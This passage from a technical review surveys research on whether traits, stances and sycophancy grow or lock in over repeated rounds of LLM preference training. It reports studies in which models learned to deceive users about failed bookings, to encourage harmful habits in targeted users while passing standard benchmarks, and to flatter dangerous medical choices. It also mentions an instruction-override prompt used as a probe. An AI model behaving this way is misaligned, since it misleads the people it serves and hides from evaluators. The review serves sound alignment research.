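Usually the trait faded or stayed level. The bliss score of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, hardly changed with 250 or 1,000 answers per cycle. With enough initial examples, the trait lasted for at least 20 cycles. The trait grew in scattered configurations with very little data. For example, the same model became steadily more superstitious when it started from 24 examples and each cycle used 30 or 40 answers. With 26 examples, its score fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle.

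The growth was also hard to reproduce. The team ran ten repeats of each configuration in which a trait had grown. When they kept the model that had first learned the trait and changed only the later random draws, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 runs. When they also retrained that first model, the trait grew in one of 170. Hopelessness was the most repeatable trait, growing in 20 of 30 reruns from the same first model.

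Sampling error probably explains part of this pattern. Nobody selects among the answers, so a model that imitated its predecessor perfectly would show a trait exactly as often. But if half of a model's answers show the trait, the proportion in a sample of 30 will typically be off by 9 percentage points, and the next copy learns that error. With a sample of 1,000, the typical error is 1.6 points.

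The team repeated the loop with free-form documents to imitate how model-written text ends up in pretraining data. Models continued neutral openings, such as a headline about a science competition, and the team then trained fresh copies on the results. The trait passed the 15-point threshold for amplification in 12 of 270 runs covering bliss, misalignment and pessimism about NVIDIA.

Other models may behave differently. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes work in which political bias intensified over cycles of self-training, and Roe and colleagues cite a similar result for GPT-2, a much older and weaker model. The survey also reports that models which judge their own answers during training increasingly favour their own writing. This is a form of the familiarity effect that could make two copies of a model diverge.

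### Growth under continued DPO

In the DPO version, the first round used 100 pairs. The preferred answer in each came from the set of trait examples and the rejected one from the initial model. From the second round on, the latest model wrote the preferred answers and the initial model wrote the rejected ones, with no judge comparing them. Roe and colleagues intended this to represent users who keep preferring the most recent model. Each round started from the previous round's model, which also served as the reference. The rounds were small, with 40 to 160 pairs that the model saw once, and $\beta$ ranged from 0.025 to 0.4.

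Under this scheme, Qwen3-4B became more blissful and more superstitious with each round, and in some runs the score reached its maximum. Misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment barely grew. These increases occurred across a wide range of settings, unlike those under imitation. After the first round, the scores were still close to the initial model's, and the judge could hardly detect the difference that later rounds magnified.

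Carrying the weights forward does not by itself produce this growth. When the team trained one model on its own documents without restarts, they saw no significant growth. Starting from the previous model instead of the original also made little difference to hopelessness under supervised fine-tuning.

When each DPO round restarted from the initial model, traits mostly stopped growing. The exception used a large dataset per round and a constant learning rate instead of the usual decaying one, but even then the scores stopped rising after the second round.

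### Why preferring the latest model amplifies a trait

Part of the growth follows directly from the choice of pairs. Suppose that model $C$ writes every preferred answer and model $R$ every rejected one. As Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, point out, the reward that best explains such labels is $\log(p_C/p_R)$, the logarithm of how much likelier an answer is under $C$ than under $R$. In the experiment by Roe and colleagues, $C$ is the previous round's policy $\pi_{j-1}$ and $R$ is the initial model $\pi_0$. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum of one round gives

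$$\pi_j(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_{j-1}(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The policy learns to exaggerate whatever already separates it from the initial model. Let $d_j$ be the change since the initial model in the log-odds that an answer shows the trait. If answers that show the trait differ from the rest only in that respect, then

$$d_j = \left(1 + \frac{1}{\beta}\right) d_{j-1} \;\text{ (continued)}, \qquad d_j = \frac{1}{\beta}\, d_{j-1} \;\text{ (restarted)}$$

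At $\beta = 0.1$, each round multiplies the change by 11 with continued training and by 10 with restarts. Suppose the initial model is superstitious in 10% of its answers and the first round raises this to 12%. The next round's optimum is 51% with continued training and 46% with restarts, and one more round takes both above 99.99%.

If every round reached its optimum, restarting would hardly help. It did help in the experiment, most likely because a round of 160 pairs or fewer stops far short of the optimum and so moves the policy only a limited distance. Continued training adds these distances together, while restarted training covers roughly the same distance from the same starting point each time. This would also explain why the trait rose and then levelled off in the one restarted configuration where it grew. If this explanation is right, the protection depends on short rounds, and a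 developer who trains on hundreds of thousands of comparisons might see a trait grow even with restarts.

Roe and colleagues also tested a more realistic comparison, in which the rejected answers came from the model two rounds back instead of the initial model. Superstition again grew reliably. In the formula, $\pi_{j-2}$ replaces $\pi_0$, so each round repeats and enlarges the most recent change, whatever its direction. A developer whose users always prefer the newest release to the previous one would be in roughly this position.

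Roe and colleagues acknowledge that real users would probably stop preferring the newest model once it began to talk about the Spiral. In their experiment, however, every round rewarded more of the trait, and they never tried to remove it after it had saturated. The results therefore show that a small early difference can grow large while preferences keep favoring the same trait. They give no evidence about lock-in, because a few rounds that preferred the initial model's answers might have undone the change.

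Blank and colleagues found the same mechanism in a realistic training process, although with only one round of DPO. They studied OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They asked the model factual questions that it answered correctly, had the user object, and counted how often it switched to a wrong answer. It switched 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO. The rate then stayed about the same through a later stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, so the sycophancy persisted through further training that was not designed to reduce it.

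For about half of the DPO data, a large Qwen model wrote all the preferred answers and a very small one wrote all the rejected ones. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in to the user. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, and training with the labels reversed produced 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of answer-writing models, the log ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates explained most of the variation in the trained model's rate ($R^2 = 0.76$).

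None of this was visible in the data. Only 11 of about 260,000 comparisons involved a user correcting a fact, and in those 11 the preferred answer never abandoned a correct claim to please the user. Training on the preferred answers alone, by imitation, produced less than half of DPO's increase, which matches the contrast between imitation and DPO in the work of Roe and colleagues. A developer could therefore introduce a trait in the first round that no annotator had favoured. However, the effect depends on how much the preferred and rejected answers differ. *Value Drifts* (2025) attributes the small effect of common preference datasets on models' stances to preferred and rejected answers taking nearly the same positions.

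The two models with rates of 35% and 0.6% are almost exactly what the two-copy test for lock-in requires, because they began from the same weights and trained on the same answers with opposite labels. Training both models on identical later rounds that penalise sycophancy would show how much of the difference remains.

### Variety and coherence as a trait grows

Roe and colleagues tested whether a model's answers become more alike as a trait saturates. They measured the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each point in an answer, by sampling five answers to each prompt, averaging the negative log-probability per token, and exponentiating the result. In the superstition experiment, the trait and the branching factor both rose in every run with at least 80 pairs per round, so the model's wording became less predictable as it converged on the trait.

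In three runs, the branching factor later fell sharply. These runs combined 120 or 160 pairs per round with a weak KL penalty ($\beta$ of 0.025 or 0.05). In this experiment, the answers narrowed as they lost coherence, after the trait had begun to grow.

The branching factor measures only variety in wording. A hundred answers that all tell the user to trust their lucky star could score highly if each phrased it differently. A fuller test would also count the distinct pieces of advice the model gives, since a later judge would need to see those alternatives.

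As a trait grew, the answers usually got worse in other ways. In the imitation and document experiments, the judge's coherence scores fell steeply, and responses became short and repetitive. Roe and colleagues see this as a natural limit, because a developer would notice a model that had stopped making sense. They consider continued DPO the most worrying case, since its coherence scores stayed fairly high.

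Sycophancy is also an exception to this limit. In the few imitation runs where it grew, the answers became repetitive praise but stayed fluent. The models congratulated users for stopping their medication or replacing surgery with essential oils, and never advised against these choices. Most users would recognise a string of lucky emojis as a malfunction, but someone who receives fluent approval of a bad plan may rate the answer highly.

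Each trait had only 12 test prompts, all single-turn. The imitation experiments included a 70-billion-parameter model, but the main DPO results come from a 4-billion-parameter model.

### Policies that could not recover

Wolf and colleagues studied reward overoptimisation, in which a policy's score under the reward model keeps rising while the real quality of its answers falls. This happens because the reward model only approximates the judge, and a policy trained against it for long enough learns to produce answers that the reward model overrates. In most runs the reward models had 70 million parameters, a hundredth of the judge's size, so the policy had many errors to exploit.

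In each of the four rounds, the judge compared new answers from the latest policy, and a new reward model was trained on those comparisons. The policy was then trained against this reward model for 6,000 steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Most configurations ran with eight random seeds. In the first round, the judge's average score dropped sharply below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats from the SFT model.

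The three ways of starting the next round then led to different outcomes. Policies that restarted from the SFT model, with reward models trained on all comparisons so far, improved in every round, though by less after the third. Policies that continued from the previous weights overoptimised again in round two, and their average score from the judge never rose above zero in rounds three and four.

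The compromise, linear interpolation, starts a round from

$$\theta_k^{\mathrm{init}} = (1-\eta)\,\theta_{k-1}^{\mathrm{init}} + \eta\,\theta_{k-1}$$

where $\theta_{k-1}^{\mathrm{init}}$ are the weights from which the previous round started, $\theta_{k-1}$ are the weights it ended with, and $\eta$ sets how much of its progress to keep. These policies improved on average from round to round, but the seeds that had overoptimised most severely did not recover either. Interpolation worked better with a reward model of 160 million parameters. Wolf and colleagues suggest that larger reward models both provoke less overoptimisation and give clearer guidance on how to recover.

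This is the strongest sign of lock-in in the multi-round experiments. The later rounds included new judgements of the faulty answers, so they opposed the fault, and they lasted as long as the round that caused it. The KL penalty is very unlikely to have kept the policies from changing. Its coefficient was 0.0001, so even a move of 200 nats would lower the reward by only 0.02 points. Wolf and colleagues instead blame falling entropy. After prolonged training, a continued policy's answers were so predictable that reinforcement learning had little variation to work with. This matches the theoretical argument that a policy can stop producing the samples it would need to change.

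However, the experiment doesn't isolate entropy as the cause. Each continued policy also wrote the answers used to train its next reward model. If those answers were uniformly bad, the reward model would have learned little about good ones. Training a stuck policy against a reward model from a successful restarted run would distinguish between these explanations. If the policy recovered, the comparisons were the cause. If it stayed stuck, its own weights or lack of variety would be the more likely cause.

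Tone may be easier to reverse than overoptimisation. A policy that has learned to exploit a tiny reward model may have lost some of its ability to write good answers, while an effusive assistant can usually write a plain answer when asked. However, the simulated judge always penalised bad answers, whereas human judges may not penalise flattery.

The judge's tastes also stayed the same, so old judgements stayed valid, and pooling all comparisons worked best. If a developer's tastes changed between rounds, pooling could instead make the model keep an old tone.

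Restarting from the initial model can also fail when the trait comes back through that model's own answers. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, restarted from the same initial model in each of five rounds. A trait that tended to appear in that model's better answers still grew rapidly in the first three rounds, more slowly in the fourth, and much less in the fifth, when quality also improved more slowly.

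### Errors that pass through the reference model

*TPMM-DPO* tests how far a moving reference carries label errors from one round to the next. The experiment ran three rounds on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with $\beta = 0.1$. A separate reward model compared the policy's answers, and the researchers then deliberately swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of the pairs. GPT-4.1-nano judged how often each round's model beat the SFT model.

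| Share of labels swapped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% |

With clean labels, the model improved in every round, so a moving reference is not harmful in itself. With 10% or 30% of the labels swapped, the model improved in round two and got worse in round three. *TPMM-DPO* attributes this decline to errors that build up through the reference. With 70% swapped, most labels were wrong in every round, which is enough to explain the decline.

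The drop at 10% noise is only 1.8 points, which could be sampling error, since each win rate on the 1,000-prompt test set has an error of about 1.5 points. The result on prompts from a different dataset is more convincing. At the same noise level, the win rate there fell from 57.4% to 51.1% between rounds two and three, which removed nearly all of the advantage over the SFT model.

Accumulated label noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation. With unlimited data and full training, random errors would slow the improvement without reversing it, since most labels are still correct when 10% or 30% are swapped. The reversal must have another cause, such as overfitting to the particular mistakes in a finite dataset. The proposed remedy, a reference model that averages the weights of all earlier policies, also helped when no labels had been swapped. It raised the third-round win rate from 63.9%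 to 70.8%, so it must correct more than the injected errors.

Random swaps also favour no particular tone or stance, so they are a poor model of annotators who consistently like flattery. The study measured overall win rates, so a model's tone could have drifted a long way without affecting the results. However, the study found that a third round can undo much of what the second achieved, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that early rounds lock the policy in place.

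### Rounds that reward style or approval

Small habits of style can grow even when nobody intends to reward them. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained a Llama 3 model that already used bold text and lists heavily. They sampled five answers to each prompt, had a reward model pick the best and worst, and applied DPO. Both habits grew stronger with all four reward models they tried, including one trained on data from which they had removed every example containing bold text or lists.

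A few examples can create such a preference. When the researchers added comparisons that favoured lists, making up only 0.7% of the training data, a reward model went from choosing a list over the same answer without one 51% of the time to 77.5% of the time. Zhang and colleagues argue that methods that repeatedly sample from the current policy, such as iterative DPO, are especially prone to exploiting these preferences because formatting is easier to change than content.

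Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether repeated rounds could overturn a character that a developer had already trained. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had tuned to behave safely. In each round, language models playing users talked to the latest policy and rated its answers thumbs up or down. The researchers then trained the policy on these ratings with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a method related to DPO that learns from individual good and bad answers without needing pairs.

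Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in users who wanted encouragement and to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. It also agreed with users' political views, however extreme, though it had been fairly sycophantic on political questions from the start. In the other settings, the problem behaviour was mostly very rare at first and could be found only by random sampling during training. A stance that is rare in the initial policy can therefore still take over.

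The result counts against a general claim that character trained early becomes fixed, since later rounds that rewarded the opposite removed the caution Meta had trained into the model. Adding established safety comparisons to every round did little to preserve that caution, even when they made up 75% of the training data. However, Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward harmful answers, so the rounds applied more consistent pressure than most real feedback would.

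The study also shows that researchers can miss a change in character if they average a model's behaviour over ordinary prompts after each round. When only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and behaved normally with everyone else. It scored no differently from the initial model on standard sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks.

Different kinds of sycophancy can change separately, so tracking only one kind can miss changes in the others. In one reinforcement-learning run in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), a 52-billion-parameter model became more sycophantic in its feedback on users' work and in its factual answers, while its tendency to repeat users' mistakes showed no clear trend.

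## Experiments that instil a stance and then train against it

The most direct test of lock-in deliberately gives a model a stance and then trains it towards the opposite one. If the original stance survives, the later data may have favoured the opposite stance only weakly. Or the objective may have penalised departures from the reference model, which anchors the policy to the stance it held when the round began. Or the data and the objective may both have favoured the new stance, and the model still failed to adopt it. In the first case, the result is not evidence for or against lock-in. In the second, a developer can loosen the anchor by lowering the penalty weight $\beta$ or running more rounds. A model that could not change despite a clear signal would be a much harder problem.

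### Eleven models with different politics

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained models on American survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answered differently. Each question had two to five numbered options, and the model replied with a number. The researchers generated 25 variants of each of 100 questions, trained on the variants and tested on the original wording. They also tested the models on another 100 questions left out of training, to see whether a preference carried over.

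The main measure is the agreement score:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{n_D}{n_D + n_R}$$

Here $n_D$ is the number of questions on which the model's most likely option matches the Democratic majority answer, and $n_R$ is the number on which it matches the Republican one. A model that matches Democrats on 70 questions, Republicans on 28 and neither group on two scores 70/98, or 0.71. Because the score counts only the most likely option, a model that gives the Democratic answer 51% probability and the Republican answer 49% on every question scores the same as one that always gives the Democratic answer 100%.

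Liu and colleagues used SFT to train eleven copies of Llama-3.1-8B on mixtures that ran from 0% to 100% Democratic answers. The resulting models scored from 0.00 to 0.99. They then trained each model along five paths, trying all eleven mixtures in the final stage of each path. Three paths added a single stage of SFT, DPO or GRPO. The other two added both DPO and GRPO, one in each order. In these longer paths the middle stage repeated the starting mixture, so the most Republican model received Republican data twice before the researchers tried to change it.

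That model began with a score of 0.00. The table shows which percentages of Democratic answers in the final stage left it Republican (below 0.4), balanced (0.4 to 0.6) or Democratic (above 0.6).

| Earlier stages | Final stage | Ended Republican | Ended balanced | Ended Democratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | SFT | 0–40% | 50% | 60–100% |
| SFT | DPO | 0–60% | 70% | 80–100% |
| SFT | GRPO | 0–100% | never | never |
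| SFT, GRPO | DPO | 0–60% | 70%, 100% | 80–90% |
| SFT, DPO | GRPO | 0–100% | never | never |

A second round of SFT on balanced data erased the model's Republican preference. DPO needed a clear majority of opposing answers to do so, and GRPO left the model Republican even when every reward favoured the Democratic answer.

The model trained only on Democratic answers, which scored 0.98, gave similar results. DPO reversed its preference once at least 70% of the preferred answers were Republican. GRPO balanced the preference when at least 80% were Republican, but never reversed it. If a DPO stage had first reinforced the Democratic preference, the model stayed Democratic after GRPO, whatever the share of Republican answers.

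Milder preferences were easier to remove. When GRPO followed DPO, no mixture restored balance for four of the eleven starting models. When DPO followed GRPO, the same was true for three. DPO alone and GRPO alone each failed for at most two, and SFT never failed. The two-stage sequences gave different results with other base models. With OLMo-2-7B, GRPO after DPO failed for eight of eleven models, while DPO after GRPO failed for none.

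### Why the methods gave different results

SFT and DPO have different optimal results on a balanced dataset. SFT trains a model to imitate examples, so if half are Democratic and half Republican, the ideal result is a model that gives each answer half the time, whatever it did before. DPO trains on comparisons between answers. If the Democratic answer is preferred in half the comparisons and the Republican one in the other half, the preferences cancel out, and the best policy under the DPO objective is the reference model itself.

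The formula for the optimum of one round makes this precise. If a share $p$ of the comparisons prefers the Democratic answer, then

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(D)}{\pi^*(R)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(D)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(R)} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

At $p = 0.5$ the last term is zero, which matches Liu and colleagues' finding that DPO on balanced data left their models close to where they had started. With their $\beta = 0.1$, a 70% majority multiplies the odds of the Democratic answer by about 4,800, and an 80% majority multiplies them by about a million. If DPO came close to its optimum, the most Republican model must have started with odds of roughly 1 to 4,800 for the Democratic option on a typical question, which is plausible after three passes through one-sided data.

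The stance survived moderate majorities in DPO because the training penalizes departures from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of that penalty. At $\beta = 0.05$, the same calculation gives balance at a majority of about 60%.

The explanation for GRPO must be different, because Liu and colleagues ran it with no KL penalty. The likely cause is that GRPO gets no training signal when all the answers in a group earn the same reward. The policy sampled eight answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.7, which lowers odds of 1 to 4,800 to about 1 to 180,000. Three passes through 2,500 prompts produce 60,000 answers, so a whole run would probably contain no Democratic answer to reward.

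If this is right, GRPO should preserve whatever stance a model holds confidently when the stage begins, even if the stance is recent. In one set of runs that tests this, Liu and colleagues took the most Republican model, made it Democratic with DPO, and then ran GRPO with rewards only for Republican answers. The model stayed Democratic. In the reverse case, the most Democratic model became Republican through DPO and stayed Republican when GRPO rewarded only Democratic answers. Intermediate mixtures gave more erratic results. With 30% Democratic answers in the GRPO stage, the originally Republican model became Republican again, and a lack of samples doesn't obviously explain why.

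These experiments also connect narrowing to lock-in. Liu and colleagues measured confidence on a scale from 0 (all options equally likely) to 1 (certainty). With balanced training data, average confidence was below 0.25 after SFT alone, about 0.7 after SFT and DPO, and over 0.9 after SFT, DPO and GRPO. DPO thus concentrated probability on one option per question, so a later GRPO stage would have few alternatives to sample.

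These results do not show that any model was incapable of changing. A second round of SFT removed the preference from every SFT-trained starting model, across three base models. However, SFT had an advantage over DPO and GRPO because its learning rate (the size of each update) was 40 times theirs. The researchers also did not run a full round of SFT on a model whose stance DPO had already reinforced. The difference between DPO and GRPO is more informative, because both used the same learning rate but only DPO could reverse the most extreme models.

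The models may not have learned political stances at all. When Liu and colleagues listed the options in reverse order, the effect of the training mixture mostly reversed too, and more Democratic training data produced more Republican answers. The models had apparently learned to favour particular option numbers. Such a habit may be easier or harder to remove than a political stance. The learned preferences were also weaker on new questions, and the researchers tested removal only on questions covered in training.

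### Stances in free text

Bhatia and colleagues, in *Value Drifts*, measured stances in ordinary prose instead of numbered options. They collected 550 questions on eleven topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", and sampled five answers to each. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral, and the researchers averaged these probabilities by topic. They repeated the measurement throughout SFT and the preference tuning that followed, using Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

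SFT changed the models' stances quickly, and the direction depended on the dataset. WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, with most of the change coming in the first tenth of training. Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers, raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. These shifts matched the data, in which 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive. Neither dataset was designed to teach political views. Bhatia and colleagues cite later work on Google's Gemini models that also found SFT to be the main source of the models' safety behaviour.

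Ordinary preference data then did little to change these stances. The researchers continued training on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, two widely used sets of comparisons. On UltraFeedback, DPO changed no stance probability by more than 0.13 across abortion, immigration and climate change. PPO and SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.20 and 0.27, so their effects were not always negligible. (SimPO is a variant of DPO without a reference model. It trains the policy until the preferred answer's average token log-probability exceeds the rejected answer's by a set margin.)

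*Value Drifts* attributes this result to a small value gap, meaning that the preferred and rejected answers in a pair take nearly the same position. The distance between the two answers' stance probabilities was close to zero for most pairs in both datasets. Most pairs differed in length, tone or style instead. A stance that survives this kind of training has therefore not been tested against any real attempt to change it.

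To try to shift the models' stances deliberately, the researchers had a larger model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They then trained one copy of each model to prefer the supportive answers and another to prefer the opposing ones. The table shows the results for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model after SFT on WildChat. Each entry is the change in the probability of the stance that the comparisons favoured.

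| Topic | Favoured stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Abortion | support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion | oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Climate action | support | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 |
| Climate action | oppose | +0.04 | +0.57 | +0.02 |
| Death penalty | support | 0.00 | +0.30 | −0.01 |
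| Death penalty | oppose | +0.14 | +0.81 | −0.01 |

According to Bhatia and colleagues, DPO amplifies stances that SFT has already made likely and only partly shifts the model towards others. Their immigration results fit this description, because the model did not come to oppose immigration in most answers. Their abortion results don't fit it, because opposition rose by 0.90 in a model that had almost always been neutral. DPO also shifted the model more towards opposition than towards support on climate action and the death penalty.

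The comparisons always favoured the same side, so they set no upper limit on the reward difference between the two sides. The DPO optimum was therefore a policy that always took that side, regardless of the reference model's behaviour. Where DPO moved the model only partway towards that side, either training ended too early or what the model learned did not fully generalise to the test questions.

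The PPO and SimPO results are harder to interpret. *Value Drifts* attributes the stability under PPO to its KL penalty, but the penalty was weak. With $\beta = 0.05$, a one-point lead in reward would multiply the odds of an answer by nearly 500 million at the optimum. SimPO has no reference model to anchor it, yet it barely moved the model towards opposition. The paper suggests that SimPO stops once it reaches its margin, but changing the margin had little effect on how far stances moved.

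A simpler possible explanation is the learning rate, which was 20 times higher for DPO than for PPO and SimPO. PPO also relied on answers sampled from the model during training, and a model that was nearly always neutral would have produced few opposing answers to reward. Repeating the comparison with matched learning rates, and with opposing answers added to PPO's samples, would help separate these explanations.

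WildChat also makes this an incomplete test of lock-in, because it mostly instilled neutrality. In a sample of its neutral examples, 62% were refusals. Teaching a model to take a position instead of declining may be easier than changing a position it already takes.

The models trained on Alpaca began with more supportive stances, so training them to oppose was a closer test of training against an existing stance. DPO raised their opposition to abortion by 0.68 and cut support by 0.46. PPO, which had hardly changed the WildChat models' stances, raised opposition by 0.35 on abortion and 0.54 on progressive economic policy. PPO's larger effect here would fit the sampling explanation if the Alpaca models gave a wider range of answers. However, the appendix reports identical changes for the Llama and Qwen models on all eleven topics, so at least one set is almost certainly a mistake.

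### Which way $\beta$ works in DPO

*Value Drifts* also reports that a smaller $\beta$ keeps DPO closer to the reference model, while a larger one allows bigger changes. This conflicts with the standard formula for the optimum, in which a smaller $\beta$ lets the same reward difference move the policy further. It also conflicts with the paper's account of PPO, in which a large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the reference model, because PPO and DPO have the same optimum.

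The claim could still hold in short training runs. The gradient of the DPO loss includes $\beta$ as a factor, so a smaller $\beta$ shrinks the raw gradient and could slow the early steps. But commonly used optimisers such as Adam rescale gradients, which largely cancels a constant factor.

The paper also argues that DPO learns most from preferred answers to which the reference model already assigns high probability. At the start of training, however, the loss weights every pair equally, because it depends only on how far the policy has moved from the reference. Unless a replication shows otherwise, a developer who wants DPO to overturn a stance should lower $\beta$.

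### Same stance, different history

A model can adopt a new stance and still carry traces of the old one. Liu and colleagues looked for such traces by pushing 297 Llama models away from their current political preference in five ways. Two changed the prompt by adding either an endorsement of the opposing answer, such as a statement that most people choose it, or an override telling the model to disregard its instructions and give that answer. A third added a steering vector to the model's internal activations. The last two changed the weights, either by halving the update from the final training stage or by fine-tuning the model on 40 opposing answers to other questions.

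The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model switches to the other side's answer after the intervention, out of those where it gave its own side's answer before. The table compares models that all ended up Democratic after two stages but had different preferences after the first.

| Preference after first stage | Endorsement | Override | Steering | Halved update | 40 opposing examples |
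|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 2% | 14% | 8% | 1% | 26% |
| Balanced | 9% | 39% | 30% | 13% | 29% |
| Republican | 1% | 2% | 5% | 59% | 37% |

Models that began with balanced data were the easiest to sway with a prompt. Those trained on Republican data and then Democratic data were at least as resistant as those trained on Democratic data throughout. Resistance therefore seems to depend on whether the first stage was one-sided, not on which side it favoured. This may be because one-sided data teaches a model to answer confidently, whereas balanced data teaches it that either answer may be right.

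By contrast, halving the final weight update returned many of the switched models to Republican answers. This is largely to be expected, because the final stage had moved them all the way from one side to the other, and removing half of that movement leaves them somewhere in between.

Fine-tuning on 40 examples is a better test, because it measures how easily the old preference comes back. Models that had switched to the Democratic side were easier to flip than those that had always been Democratic, even when the final training method was the same. With DPO as the final stage, fine-tuning on the 40 examples flipped 63% of answers in the switched models and 34% in the others. With SFT, the figures were 21% and 12%. The Qwen and OLMo models were also easier to flip with the 40 examples if a later stage had changed their first preference.

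A later round can therefore reverse a stance without fully erasing it. But these groups include every model with a score above 0.6, and the switched models may have started closer to that boundary. A fairer comparison would match models on both score and confidence.

Traces of a preference can also pass to other models. Liu and colleagues had pairs of teacher models with opposite preferences answer the same 5,000 questions about mathematics, general knowledge or common sense, and then trained smaller student models on the answers. Some pairs differed in political preference, and others leaned towards groups with different education or religion. The teachers' agreement scores differed by 63 percentage points on average across the pairs, and the students' by 1.5 to 5.6 points, depending on the student model. Restarting from clean weights would thus remove most of a preference, but a little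 could return if the new model were trained on the old model's answers, even to unrelated questions.

### Reverting towards pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that pretraining has the strongest lasting influence on a model. They call a model's tendency to return to its pretrained behaviour elasticity. Their theory treats a language model as a way of compressing its training data, since a model that predicts a text well can encode it in fewer bits. Training on a small amount of new data worsens the compression of earlier datasets, and the smallest datasets are affected fastest. If the pretraining data is 1,000 times as large as the alignment data, the fit to the alignment data deteriorates about 1,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data.

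They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further. The theorem assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data and a model trained on all the datasets together, so it doesn't account for the order of training. Under the theorem, an early preference round therefore has no advantage over a later round of the same size.

Ji and colleagues tested whether models resist moving away from pretraining. They saved models at three points during SFT and had each answer new prompts. They then trained earlier models on later models' answers, and later models on earlier models' answers. The second gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, although some differences were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). The lower loss could also mean that the earlier models wrote more predictable text, which would be easier for any model to learn.

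A second experiment trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews and then on up to 2,000 negative ones, and repeated the procedure with safe and unsafe answers. Models given more positive or safe data scored higher on those qualities before the second stage, but their scores then fell faster and ended lower than those of the other models. The lower end point is surprising, whereas a longer fall would be expected from a higher start. The initial drop was also faster in larger models and in those with more pretraining.

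More training on a behaviour made it easier to reverse, which is close to the opposite of lock-in. This seems to contradict the DPO results of Liu and colleagues, where stronger preferences needed more opposing data. But those runs had an anchor that favoured the current stance, and under SFT the strength of the starting preference made little difference. The models in the survey experiments also had no earlier political stance to return to, because the base models chose the first option on at least 95% of questions before training. Elasticity would make an acquired habit that is rare in pretraining text easier for a developer to remove and harder to preserve.

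Later work suggests that a model's return toward its pretrained version depends on the new training data. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two safety-trained models on 3,000 harmless examples chosen in different ways. Examples that required large weight changes moved the models closer to their pretrained versions, and damaged safety more, than examples that required moderate changes. In a Qwen model, the success rate of harmful requests rose from 2.1% to 18.4% with the large-change examples and to 5.8% with the moderate-change ones.

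Many of the damaging examples required terse answers from models that had learned to write long ones. A later round can therefore weaken an earlier trait just by using answers in a different format. There is weaker evidence that later training specifically pulls a model back towards its pretrained state. Bach and colleagues compared the direction of the weight changes with the direction back to the pretrained model and found only modest correlations (0.18 to 0.41) in parts of the final layer and none in the middle layers.

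*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested whether reversing a trained behaviour erases the effects of the earlier training. In one experiment, models were trained to write positive film reviews, then trained in the opposite direction until their behaviour scores returned to the starting level. They still assigned the original positive reviews a higher probability than the base model did. The average log-probability per token was −3.000 for the base model, −2.893 after 128 steps of positive training followed by reversal, and −2.874 after 1,024 steps followed by reversal. The last figure means that tokens were, on average, about 13% more likely than under the base model.

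Models with more of the original training also relearned the positive behaviour faster, much as the switched models of Liu and colleagues returned more readily to their first preference. A tendency to return to pretrained behaviour cannot by itself explain such differences between models that behave the same way. Some of the improvement in prediction may reflect general familiarity with film reviews, since most of it appeared within the first 128 steps. The traces of the original training had no visible effect on the scored behaviour, but they could matter if a later round rewarded the old trait again.

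## Experiments on personas: how firmly they hold and how easily they change

The experiments on stances trained models on particular questions. Studies of personas test whether traits also change together, so that training on a narrow task changes a model's whole character. If they do, one early round of training could set many traits that its data didn't cover, but one later round could also replace them all. Most of these studies use prompts to test a persona while the weights stay fixed, and far fewer test whether further training can change it.

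### Selecting a character from pretraining

To predict the next line of a novel or a forum thread, a model has to represent the person writing or speaking, including their goals and manner. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that pretraining therefore teaches the model many characters, and that later tuning selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They say the idea is not new and that they want to name it and collect the evidence for it.

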